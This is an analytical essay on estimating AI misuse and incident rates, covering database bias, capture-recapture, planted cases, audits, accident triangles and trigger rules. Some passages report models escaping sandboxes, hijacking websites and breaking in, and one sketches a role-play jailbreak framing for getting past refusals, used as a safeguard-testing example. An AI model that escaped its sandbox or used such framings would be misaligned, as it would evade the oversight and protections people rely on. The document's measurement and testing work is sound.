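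Counts can also rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a product is. In 2007 and 2008 New Zealand pharmacies switched to a new version of a thyroid drug that looked and tasted different but had the same active ingredient. Reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*. The article attributes this mainly to patients' expectations, which can produce real symptoms, so some of the increase was probably real illness. The reporting rate rose roughly 2,000-fold, but that is not evidence of a similar rise in the drug's toxicity.

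### What the AI incident databases contain

The most widely quoted incident counts come from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and reports that the yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the AI Index for a 2023 total of 149. The total therefore grew by more than half in both 2024 and 2025. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years also change.

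People use AI far more than they did in 2023, and journalists write about it far more, so the number of recorded incidents would have risen even if each use had become safer. The database depends mainly on news articles that volunteers submit. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall even if just as many occurred.

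The OECD's monitor collects news automatically in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Part of the difference comes from duplicates. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it may record an incident again when a newspaper returns to the story a month later.

News coverage favours some companies and some harms. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that these databases probably undercount harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because such harms rarely produce a single event to report. Specialised collections have similar problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) got its largest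 block of records from one independent research site, and its creators caution that none of their counts estimates how often AI agents fail.

Press attention can increase as danger decreases. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became less frequent.

In one AI example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations in the United States each year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual people, and 12 for 2025, of which six were about individuals and the rest were safety tests and general warnings. The researchers separately estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, using OpenAI's published data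 on such conversations and figures for the number of chatbot users.

The number of individual cases in the database tripled, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. Conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60% to about a third. Someone who looked only at the database might have concluded that chatbots were handling these conversations worse. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The gap between 12 entries and 4 million conversations also does not measure underreporting, because most of those conversations did not lead to anything a journalist could have covered.

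The researchers could make this kind of estimate because OpenAI had published how often the subject came up. When they tried the same method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the danger per use was rising or falling, because criminals do not disclose which tools they use and most failed attacks go unreported. A developer designing a misuse trigger would have the same difficulty with public data and need to measure how well it detects misuse itself.

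### Tens of thousands of episodes

The numbers inside the companies are much larger. In September 2026, Mills reported tens of thousands of episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which came from both tests and real use and included failed attempts. Mills's unnamed sources said the episodes ranged from escaping sandboxes and setting up message boards to hijacking websites, and that staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour in some of the tests. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and many had not become public.

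The 362 incidents in the database and these tens of thousands of episodes count different things, so their ratio of about 1% is not the share of AI incidents the public hears about. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more on their models, and a model that misbehaved in 1.5% of a million test runs would produce 15,000 episodes before it had any customers. To estimate underreporting, an outsider would need to know how many of the episodes happened in real use and how many of those harmed someone, but the companies had published neither figure. Mills's sources also expected the number of episodes to grow as the search continued, so the total partly reflects how far the search had gone.

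Automated monitors miss many incidents even when a company has strong reasons to want them to work. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from tools built for other kinds of software.

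These incidents were reliability failures such as slow responses, failed deployments and nonsensical answers, so the 38.3% doesn't directly apply to misuse. It also leaves out incidents that both people and monitors missed. That group is probably much larger for misuse, because a criminal who gets a working exploit won't complain the way a customer who gets nonsense from a chatbot does. The victims are the people most likely to notice, but they often don't know that a model was involved.

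### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, returning them and later catching a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the larger the estimated population. Epidemiologists apply this method, called capture-recapture, to overlapping lists of cases, and the Swedish researchers used it for workplace injuries.

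Suppose one organisation has a list of 60 AI incidents from last year, another has a list of 40, and 12 incidents are on both. The second organisation found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 must be a fifth of the total, which is therefore 200. The general formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200.

The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so by this estimate 112 are on neither. When the overlap is this small, the result is sensitive to its exact size. With eight shared incidents the estimated total would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. The usual 95% range for the total in this example is about 115 to 285.

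The method can work well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared two-list estimates of work-related deaths in Norway with the number that researchers identified by combining four registers, and found no significant difference. But deaths are unusually easy to define and match between lists, and these lists came from separate institutions.

Lists of AI incidents are often not separate in this way. The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Suppose 200 incidents happen but newspapers cover only 80 of them, and both organisations compile their lists from newspapers. The first finds 60 of the 80 and the second finds 40. Since the second has found half of the incidents in the news, it will have found about 30 of the first one's 60. The estimate is then

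(60 × 40) / 30 = 80.

This is the number of incidents that made the news. The other 120 could not have appeared on either list, so they did not affect the overlap between the lists.

The estimate can also be too low when some incidents are easier to find than others, even if the organisations use different sources. Suppose there are 100 dramatic incidents and 100 quiet ones, and each list contains half of the dramatic ones and a tenth of the quiet ones. Each list has 60 incidents, and about 26 are on both (25 dramatic and one quiet). The formula gives 138 instead of 200. Applied to each kind of incident separately, it gives 100 and 100, the correct totals. In practice an overlap of one is far too small to rely on, but researchers with more data often divide it in this way. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), for example, groups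 incidents by period or region before estimating how many went unrecorded.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If two databases describe the same fraud so differently that nobody recognises it as one event, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. In the newspaper example, a reviewer who recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents would estimate a total of 120.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for the AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues cite earlier work on capture-recapture but do not use the method. They note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. An estimate from these two would still be useful as a rough minimum if someone first removed the duplicates and matched the entries carefully.

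A better pair would be a developer's list of misuse takedowns and a list of attacks from police, insurers or firms that investigate break-ins. The developer finds cases through its users' conversations and the investigators find them through the victims, so the lists are less likely to miss the same cases. They would not be fully independent, because large attacks are easier for both groups to detect and the groups share tips. Someone would also have to establish that an account on one list was behind an attack on the other, which is often impossible.

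### Planted cases

A developer can measure *d* more directly by planting test cases. For example, staff or outside testers could open 100 accounts and imitate misuse in the live product. If the monitors and investigators find 40 of these accounts, the detection rate is about 40%, with a 95% range of 30% to 50%. If they also find 20 real cases over the same period, the estimated number of real cases is 20 / 0.4 = 50, or between 40 and 67 across that range of detection rates.

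The developer can use planted cases to tell whether a rising count reflects more misuse or better detection. If it improves its monitors and then finds 80 of the next 100 planted cases and 40 real ones, the estimate is again 50. The count of real cases has doubled, but there is no sign that misuse has increased. If it finds 40 real cases but still only 40 of the planted ones, the estimate is 100, and misuse has probably doubled.

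The investigators must not know which accounts are planted, or they will look harder. The developer must also subtract the planted cases from the totals. More seriously, testers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they know about. If real attackers use better methods, the true detection rate is lower than the measured one and the estimate of 50 is too low. The developer should therefore plant several kinds of misuse and calculate a rate for each, since it may find 90% of crude spam accounts but only 10% of patient hackers.

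Hiding real cases is another way to test a detection method. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) takes confirmed collisions with animals, relabels a quarter, half or three quarters of them as ordinary crashes, and checks whether an estimate of underreporting accounts for the relabeled ones. A developer could similarly remove the flags from half of last year's confirmed misuse cases and give the logs to a new team of reviewers. These cases are more realistic than planted ones because they involve real attackers. But somebody has already found each of them once, so the new team's success rate would probably overstate how much misuse reviewers detect in general.

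An auditor can estimate the other two chances without such experiments if the developer's records are good. Counting how many of 50 confirmed detections reached the incident log gives *r*, and comparing the log with what the company published gives *p*.

### Random audits

Planted cases measure only how well monitors find the kinds of misuse testers have thought of, so finding other kinds requires reviewers to read some traffic that no monitor has flagged. The developer in the earlier biological weapons example checks 100,000 randomly chosen biology conversations each quarter. It found no harmful answers in the first quarter and three in the second.

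Suppose its users have 50 million biology conversations a quarter. Three harmful answers in a sample of 100,000 then suggest a total of about 1,500, with a 95% range of roughly 300 to 4,400. If the ordinary monitors found 15 that quarter, they would be detecting about 1% of harmful answers. The first quarter's sample had no harmful answers, but that is still consistent with a total of up to about 1,500.

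*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports of adverse drug reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found in an active surveillance study per 10,000 daily doses used. Because both rates are on the same scale, researchers can estimate underreporting without matching individual patients. An AI developer could similarly compare reports with audit findings, both per million conversations.

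Reviewers can also sample more heavily where misuse is likely. Suppose they use an automated score to identify the riskiest 1% of the 50 million conversations, then check 50,000 from this group and 50,000 from the rest. Each harmful answer they find in the risky group represents 10, while each one in the rest represents 990. If they find 30 in the risky group and none in the rest, the estimate is 300. However, the rest could still contain up to about 3,000 more, so a developer that audits only suspicious traffic may miss most of the harmful answers.

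Random audits involve examining the conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. A developer can limit the intrusion by having software check the conversations first and showing human reviewers only those it flags, but the estimate then excludes any misuse the software misses. The developer also can't audit conversations it has agreed not to store.

### Publishing the effort beside the count

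*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, treats the number of accounts Anthropic has banned as a biased measure of harm because it partly reflects how much the company invests in detection. A company that looks harder will report more cases than a careless rival with the same amount of misuse. Publishing the effort alongside the count lets readers allow for this. For the developer with the planted accounts, a report could look like this:

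| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on investigations | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Planted cases found | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Real misuse cases found | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated real cases (95% range) | 50 (40–67) | 50 (45–56) |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty in the detection rate. Including chance variation in the number of real cases found would widen them, especially in the first year.

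Reporting only the hours spent searching would not be enough, because investigators could spend them on the wrong accounts. The report should also give the date of the last search, since a company may find cases months after they happen, as Anthropic did with a break-in by one of its models. When a developer changes its monitors, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If the old version finds 10 cases and the new one finds 18 in the same traffic, readers will know that most of the next rise in reported cases is due to the new software.

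## Whether frequent minor misuse foreshadows catastrophe

Even a perfectly corrected count of AI misuse would consist mostly of small events, such as scams and clumsy attempts at hacking. A developer worried about catastrophe has to decide whether a rise in these events is a sign that one is more likely. Safety engineers have argued about a similar question since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio between minor and major accidents.

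### Heinrich's triangle

Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 21 groups of industries and arrived at one major injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Bird called it foolish to direct all effort at the few serious injuries when the other events offered a much larger basis for controlling losses (quoted in Hollnagel, 2015, *Some myths about industrial safety*).

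Many companies went further and concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. If that also held for AI, a developer could estimate the risk of catastrophe by counting scams.

Heinrich's numbers are poorly supported. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried to find the original data and could not. A co-author of a later edition of Heinrich's book told Manuele that he'd had only the earlier editions to work from. The claim also changed without explanation. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, in the second they were "similar", and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, 28 years after the first, gave the source as a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's own ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody, which companies rarely recorded.

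Heinrich also counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as a "major injury". Most of these were not even fractures. His ratio is therefore of little use for predicting deaths, and of no use for predicting explosions that kill fifteen people.

The shape of the triangle is also weak evidence that reducing minor events would prevent serious ones. Hollnagel points out that in 2012 Denmark had one or two wolves, five bison, about 100,000 horses and 28 million pigs. These numbers form a pyramid, but nobody would expect keeping fewer pigs to get rid of the wolves.

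In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, Hale (2002) argues that the belief that minor and major accidents have similar causes rests on "careless reasoning" and can lead companies to put their effort in the wrong place. BP made a similar mistake when it relied on injury rates. Hale allows that minor events can point to major ones if the analyst first sets out how a particular major accident would develop and then looks for deviations along that path.

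### Tests on large datasets

Researchers have since tested the triangle with far better data than Heinrich had. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They asked whether a mine that had more lesser events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death:

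| Event in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Injury that needed only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect came from the size of the mine. Large mines have more injuries and more deaths because more people work there, and in this model doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. After allowing for hours, events that had hurt nobody still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not. About 16 of these harmless events raised the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury.

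Yorio and Moore suggest an explanation for the surprising finding that harmless events are a better guide than injuries. About 75% of the harmless events were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. American mines have to report such falls even if nobody is injured, but they don't have to report every stumble, so the regulator had in effect selected the near misses that resembled fatal accidents.

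The result also depended on how the researchers sorted the injuries. When they totaled each mine's lost or restricted working days, mines with more than 100 had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. Mines with 16 or fewer had no higher odds. Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio exists, but that a mine that reduces its lesser events should expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown amount. Their data can't fully establish this second point, since good managers may prevent both kinds of event without one affecting the other.

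Other studies disagree about how much of the triangle is still valid. *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) covers more than 50,000 companies in Chile over 28 months and tests whether the proportions stay the same when the accident rate falls. They changed, but so little that the paper concludes the pyramid is valid for practical purposes and minor accidents are a useful signal of a firm's overall safety.

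However, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries (TRIR) and deaths in 17 years of construction data. The paper reports over 3 trillion working hours, which would take nearly 90 million full-time workers over that period, so the figure is probably a mistake. But national trends also support the finding. From 2010 to 2021, the rate of non-fatal injuries in American construction fell sharply while the death rate levelled off, which could not happen if the ratio of non-fatal injuries to deaths were fixed. Manuele cites a similar pattern in American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

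### Shared causes

These results are easier to reconcile if frequent minor events foreshadow a major one only when they share causes, so that whatever makes the minor events more frequent also makes the major one more likely. For example, rock falls that miss everyone have the same causes as rock falls that kill, while cut fingers and roof collapses mostly have different causes.

Linda Bellamy's study of Dutch accidents supports this. Among accidents involving the same type of hazard, every cause she identified for the fatal ones also appeared among the non-fatal ones, but in different proportions. Ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal explosions and 13% of the non-fatal ones. Someone who studied only the non-fatal explosions would have found the ventilation problem but underrated it.

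*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024), which summarises Bellamy's work, tested the condition on building sites. It compared three groups of cases: serious injuries and deaths, near misses that could have been fatal, and minor injuries. Experts checked each case for seven possible causes without knowing how it had ended. The first two groups did not differ on any of the causes, but minor injuries differed from both on two. Workers in the first two groups had more often lacked a direct control (a safeguard against the specific hazard that works even if someone makes a mistake) and had more often lacked a work plan or not followed it.

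Part of this result follows from the definitions. The team counted an event as a dangerous near miss only if it lacked a direct control and exposed someone to more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. These near misses were therefore bound to lack direct controls more often than minor injuries did. The finding about work plans is more informative because the definition did not require it.

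Companies can also measure the shared cause instead of waiting for events. For *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), trained observers visited sites run by 31 utility and construction organisations and recorded what share of high-energy hazards had a direct control. Organisations with a higher share had fewer serious injuries over the long term. But organisations with fewer past injuries also had better controls later, so the study does not show how much the controls contributed.

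### Fraud, hacking and weapons

To apply the condition to AI, a developer can compare the people who commit each kind of misuse, the skills they need, the obstacles that hold them back and the safeguards they have to beat. A rough comparison looks like this:

| | Fraud | Petty hacking | Attempts at mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual motive | Money | Money, curiosity or status | Ideology, revenge or a state's orders |
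| Skills | Persuasion, moving money | Programming, knowledge of networks | Laboratory work or chemical engineering |
| Main bottleneck | Reaching victims and cashing out | Finding a way in | Getting materials, then producing and delivering the weapon |
| Developer's safeguards | Fraud detection, account checks | Cyber classifiers, account checks | Biology and chemistry classifiers, account checks |

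Misusing AI for fraud has almost nothing in common with misusing it for weapons, except some of the safeguards. If romance scams double because a new payment app makes it easier to cash out, the increase is no evidence of how many people want to release a pathogen or whether they could grow one. A fall in scams would be equally uninformative, so a developer should not treat it as reassurance.

The frequency of petty hacking is a better guide to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack than to the risk of a pandemic. A teenager who breaks into a school's network and a group that shuts down a power grid both have to find and exploit a flaw, and both have to get past the same cyber classifier. But attacking the grid takes far more patience and knowledge of industrial equipment, so the number of school break-ins would still be a poor estimate of the danger to the grid.

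A smaller event is most informative when the actor and the weapon are also the same. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Nine months later the cult used sarin on the Tokyo subway. The first attack showed that the cult had both the will and the means to carry out the second, which data on ordinary Japanese crime could not have shown.

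In the earlier formula *N* × *f* × *u*, *N* is the number of people who will attempt a catastrophic attack, *f* is the share of them that the safeguards fail to stop, and *u* is the uplift they would get. Minor misuse rarely provides any information about *N* or *u*, but it can provide a good deal about *f* if the same safeguard applies to both minor and catastrophic misuse.

Suppose a fraudster gets past a model's refusals by asking it to write dialogue for a training film. Staff then use the same framing for 200 test requests about biological weapons, with the normal safeguards on. If 30 get through, the petty fraud has led staff to a serious weakness in a far more important safeguard. If none do, they can be 95% confident that the trick works on fewer than about 1.5% of such requests.

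One case of fraud is enough reason to test whether the same method also works on biology requests. A thousand more cases with the same wording would add no information about biology, but one that used a new method would justify another test. The total number of minor cases is therefore useful mainly for preventing minor misuse. For early warning of catastrophic misuse, a developer should count methods instead of cases, as the four-tier scheme does for near misses, and record how many of those methods also work on the most dangerous requests.

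### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Statisticians have another way to use small events, which is to study how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For many kinds of harm the sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. A simple model of this is a power law:

chance that an event is at least *x* times the minimum size = *x*⁻ᵃ.

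The exponent *a* sets how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose that 1,000 AI-assisted thefts a year cause losses of at least $10,000, and that someone wants to know how often a single theft will cost $100 million, which is 10,000 times the minimum:

| Exponent *a* | Chance that a given theft is this large | Average wait at 1,000 thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 years |

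So a modest difference in the exponent separates an event most executives would see during their careers from one they could reasonably ignore. The exponent is also hard to estimate from few events, because its standard error is about *a* divided by the square root of the number of events. If a developer has 100 thefts and estimates *a* at 1.2, the 95% range runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The chance of a $100 million theft could then be anywhere from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 570,000.

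Terrorism is the best-studied example of deliberate harm with a heavy tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that deaths per attack worldwide since 1968 followed a power law with an *a* of about 1.4. (They give the exponent as 2.38 because they describe the probability of an exact death toll, which has an exponent larger by one.) Clauset and Woodard (2013) later estimated an 11% to 35% chance, depending on how they modelled the tail, that at least one attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 would occur in the four decades from 1968. Although that attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, it was not extremely unlikely given the smaller ones.

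This is a success for reasoning from small events to large ones, but even with data on thousands of attacks, the highest estimate is three times the lowest. The reasoning also relies on the shared-cause condition, because the curve can be extended only if roughly the same process produces events of every size. Most attacks in the record involved bombs and guns. An engineered virus that spreads from person to person would cause harm in a different way, so we can't use a curve fitted to bombings to estimate how likely it is.

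Extrapolating from minor AI misuse to catastrophe can overstate or understate the danger. Losses from ordinary fraud may have a ceiling, since a thief can't take more than the victim owns, and a power law that ignored the ceiling would overstate the danger. Self-replicating malware may have a much heavier tail than the break-ins a developer has seen so far, so extrapolating from those break-ins could understate it. Detection bias can also make the tail look heavier than it is, if small thefts go unnoticed more often than large ones. New models can change the power law's exponent before anyone has gathered enough cases to estimate it.

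### Forecasting rare behaviour by a model

Extrapolation is better justified when the cause stays the same and only the amount of use grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this situation. A model may behave well in a test of a thousand requests and still give a dangerous answer to one of the billion it receives after release.

For each test request, the method estimates the probability that the model would produce the harmful output, even if that probability is tiny and no such output has appeared. It then measures how the highest probabilities in the sample grow as the sample gets larger. This growth follows a regular pattern, which the method extends to the number of requests expected after release.

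Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance. The exponent shrank by a sixth, from 6 to 5, when the number of requests grew tenfold. In the pattern Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase. At a million requests, three increases later, it is about 2.9, so the riskiest request has about a 1 in 800 chance of a harmful answer. A developer that had read one answer to each of its 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

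Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This makes the method a useful leading indicator. Its main assumption is that later requests resemble the test requests. This may hold for ordinary customers, but attackers search for requests that work and share them, so the riskiest request could turn up much sooner than the forecast implies. The method also predicts only what a model will output, not whether the person who receives the output will be able to use it.

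### A single warning: Tumbler Ridge

Some warnings concern a single person, so there is no rate of misuse to extrapolate from. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and an educational assistant at a school before dying by suicide, as Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence eight months earlier, in June 2025, and banned the account, but it did not tell the police. The company later said that the case had not met its standard for a referral at the time, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm.

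British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it.

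Outsiders have also had difficulty judging how clear the warning was. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Some of it has since become public. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as saying "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." If the chatbot encouraged the shooter, the conversations were a safeguard failure as well as a warning.

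A count of misuse takedowns would have included the June ban as one more closed account, and no trend in that count could have predicted the shooting. Hopkins keeps warning signs separate from his indicators. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, he cites research showing that such signs preceded virtually every major accident and that companies could have prevented the accidents by responding to them. But research that starts from accidents can't show how many similar signs led to nothing, and anyone deciding whether to call the police needs to know that too.

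Suppose a developer's monitors flag 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and five of the owners will attack someone. Reviewers pick out four of those five, along with 2% of the others, or about 200 people. If the developer refers them all, the police receive 204 names, and about one in 51 belongs to a future attacker. Those odds are far too low to justify an arrest but could well justify a visit, especially if the person has access to guns. The referrals would burden the 200 people who were venting or writing fiction, and some users may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have talked them out of violence.

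Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. But Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's claim that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. The lawsuit seeks a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

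The second account shows the limits of a ban. Banning someone who needs a model's help to build a weapon removes part of the means, but a person with a gun doesn't need the model, so a ban leaves the danger in place and may also stop the developer from seeing it. For such cases the developer needs a separate procedure with its own deadline, a named person who decides whether to contact the police, and a written reason for each decision. It could then review the cases it chose not to refer and see whether its threshold was too high, although with a handful of attackers a year it would probably have to pool its results with other companies to learn much.

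## Writing the trigger rule

Serious incidents are rare at any one company, so a trigger based on counting them must separate a real increase from chance using very small numbers. Oil refineries have the same difficulty with Tier 1 events, the worst leaks and fires under API RP 754. In 2012 the US Chemical Safety Board hired a statistician to find out how much could be learned from such counts. Manuel Gomez reported that a refinery with 2,000 workers would probably have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and that at many sites only a doubling or more could be distinguished from chance. About 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers.

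Having few incidents is good, as a board member remarked at the CSB hearing where Gomez presented these results, but it leaves little data for a trigger. Gomez's remedy was to count the more frequent events that precede serious ones, much as Hopkins had advised.

### What a small count can show

If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution:

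chance of exactly *k* events = *λ*ᵏ × *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!,

where *λ* is the average number per year and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a developer normally has two serious events a year, and the danger then doubles, so that the average becomes four. The chance that a trigger fires in a given year depends on its level:

| Events needed to fire | At the normal rate of two (false alarm) | At the doubled rate of four |
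|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

A trigger set at five gives a false alarm about once in 19 years, but if the danger doubles, it misses the change in 63% of years and takes almost three years on average to fire. A trigger set at three is much more sensitive, but it fires in about a third of normal years. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is a week of extra testing, but not if it is withdrawing a product.

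More frequent events make the choice much easier. If the developer can count a milder type of event that normally happens 20 times a year, a trigger set at 28 events also has a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would detect a doubling about 98% of the time and a 50% increase about two thirds of the time.

The period a trigger rule covers and the number of triggers it sets can both unintentionally raise the false alarm rate. A trigger that fires after five events in any twelve months, rather than only within a calendar year, has about a 13% chance of a false alarm each year, because it has many more chances to fire. Raising the level to six events brings this back to about 5%. A developer with ten separate triggers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has about a 40% chance that at least one will fire in a normal year.

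Hallowell and colleagues made a similar objection to injury rates in their 2020 paper on construction, arguing that most companies work too few hours for a year's rate to mean much. For example, a firm with 500 workers and five recordable injuries in a year has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours, but the 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 2.3, so a client who chose it over a firm with a rate of 1.5 might be rewarding luck.

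A year without any events is also weak evidence. If the true average is three a year, about 5% of years will have none, so after one clean year a developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about three. More generally, the **rule of three** puts the upper limit after *n* clean years at about 3/*n* events a year. The developer that normally has two events will have a clean year by chance about 14% of the time, and it would need three clean years in a row to show that its rate had fallen below one. If it detects only 40% of events, the limit after one clean year rises from three to 7.5.

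These calculations also assume that the developer knows its normal rate. A single past year with two events is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. Even an accurate past rate can be a bad standard, because a developer that has had 20 break-ins a year would get a trigger at 28. It is better to start from the amount of harm people are willing to accept.

Some harms never stop, so a trigger that fired whenever they existed would always be on. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger for such harms has to respond to an abnormal change. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends an approach similar to one used in finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

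### How long the response takes

Even a trigger that fires at the right moment leaves people exposed until the new safeguards work. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to discover an event, 30 to investigate it, 14 to decide what to do and 45 to install better safeguards. The exposure lasts

60 + 30 + 14 + 45 = 149 days,

or about five months. (These figures are invented, though Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false murder tip.) At the doubled rate of four events a year, there would be about 1.6 more events in that time. If the rule waits for a fifth event, the delay is much longer, since about a year passes on average between the first event and the fifth.

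Models can change several times during such a delay. Anthropic published its system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and a developer that kept up that pace would release about seven models in 149 days. By then, the new safeguards might fit a model that few people still use. A rule should therefore count events across a model's successors, unless tests show that the old weakness is gone.

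The rule may change too. Anthropic's version history (2026) begins with a policy in September 2023 and a second 13 months later. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had revised it four times by 8 July. Some revisions were minor, but one changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To prevent disputes, a trigger should specify that the version in force on the date of the event applies.

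Scheduled reviews can add to the delay. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its capability evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed tests. Its current policy requires a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models, every three to six months. That interval is reasonable for a broad review, but a developer that checked its incident count only during these reviews could take half a year to start investigating.

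The quickest way to shorten the exposure is to act before the investigation is finished. If the developer restricts the affected function within a day of discovering the event, the exposure falls from 149 days to 61. Nearly all of the remaining time is spent discovering the event, so spending on detection would then help more than faster meetings.

A developer can also slow its releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause prevents new exposure, but people can still misuse models that are already available.

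### What current frameworks do with incident data

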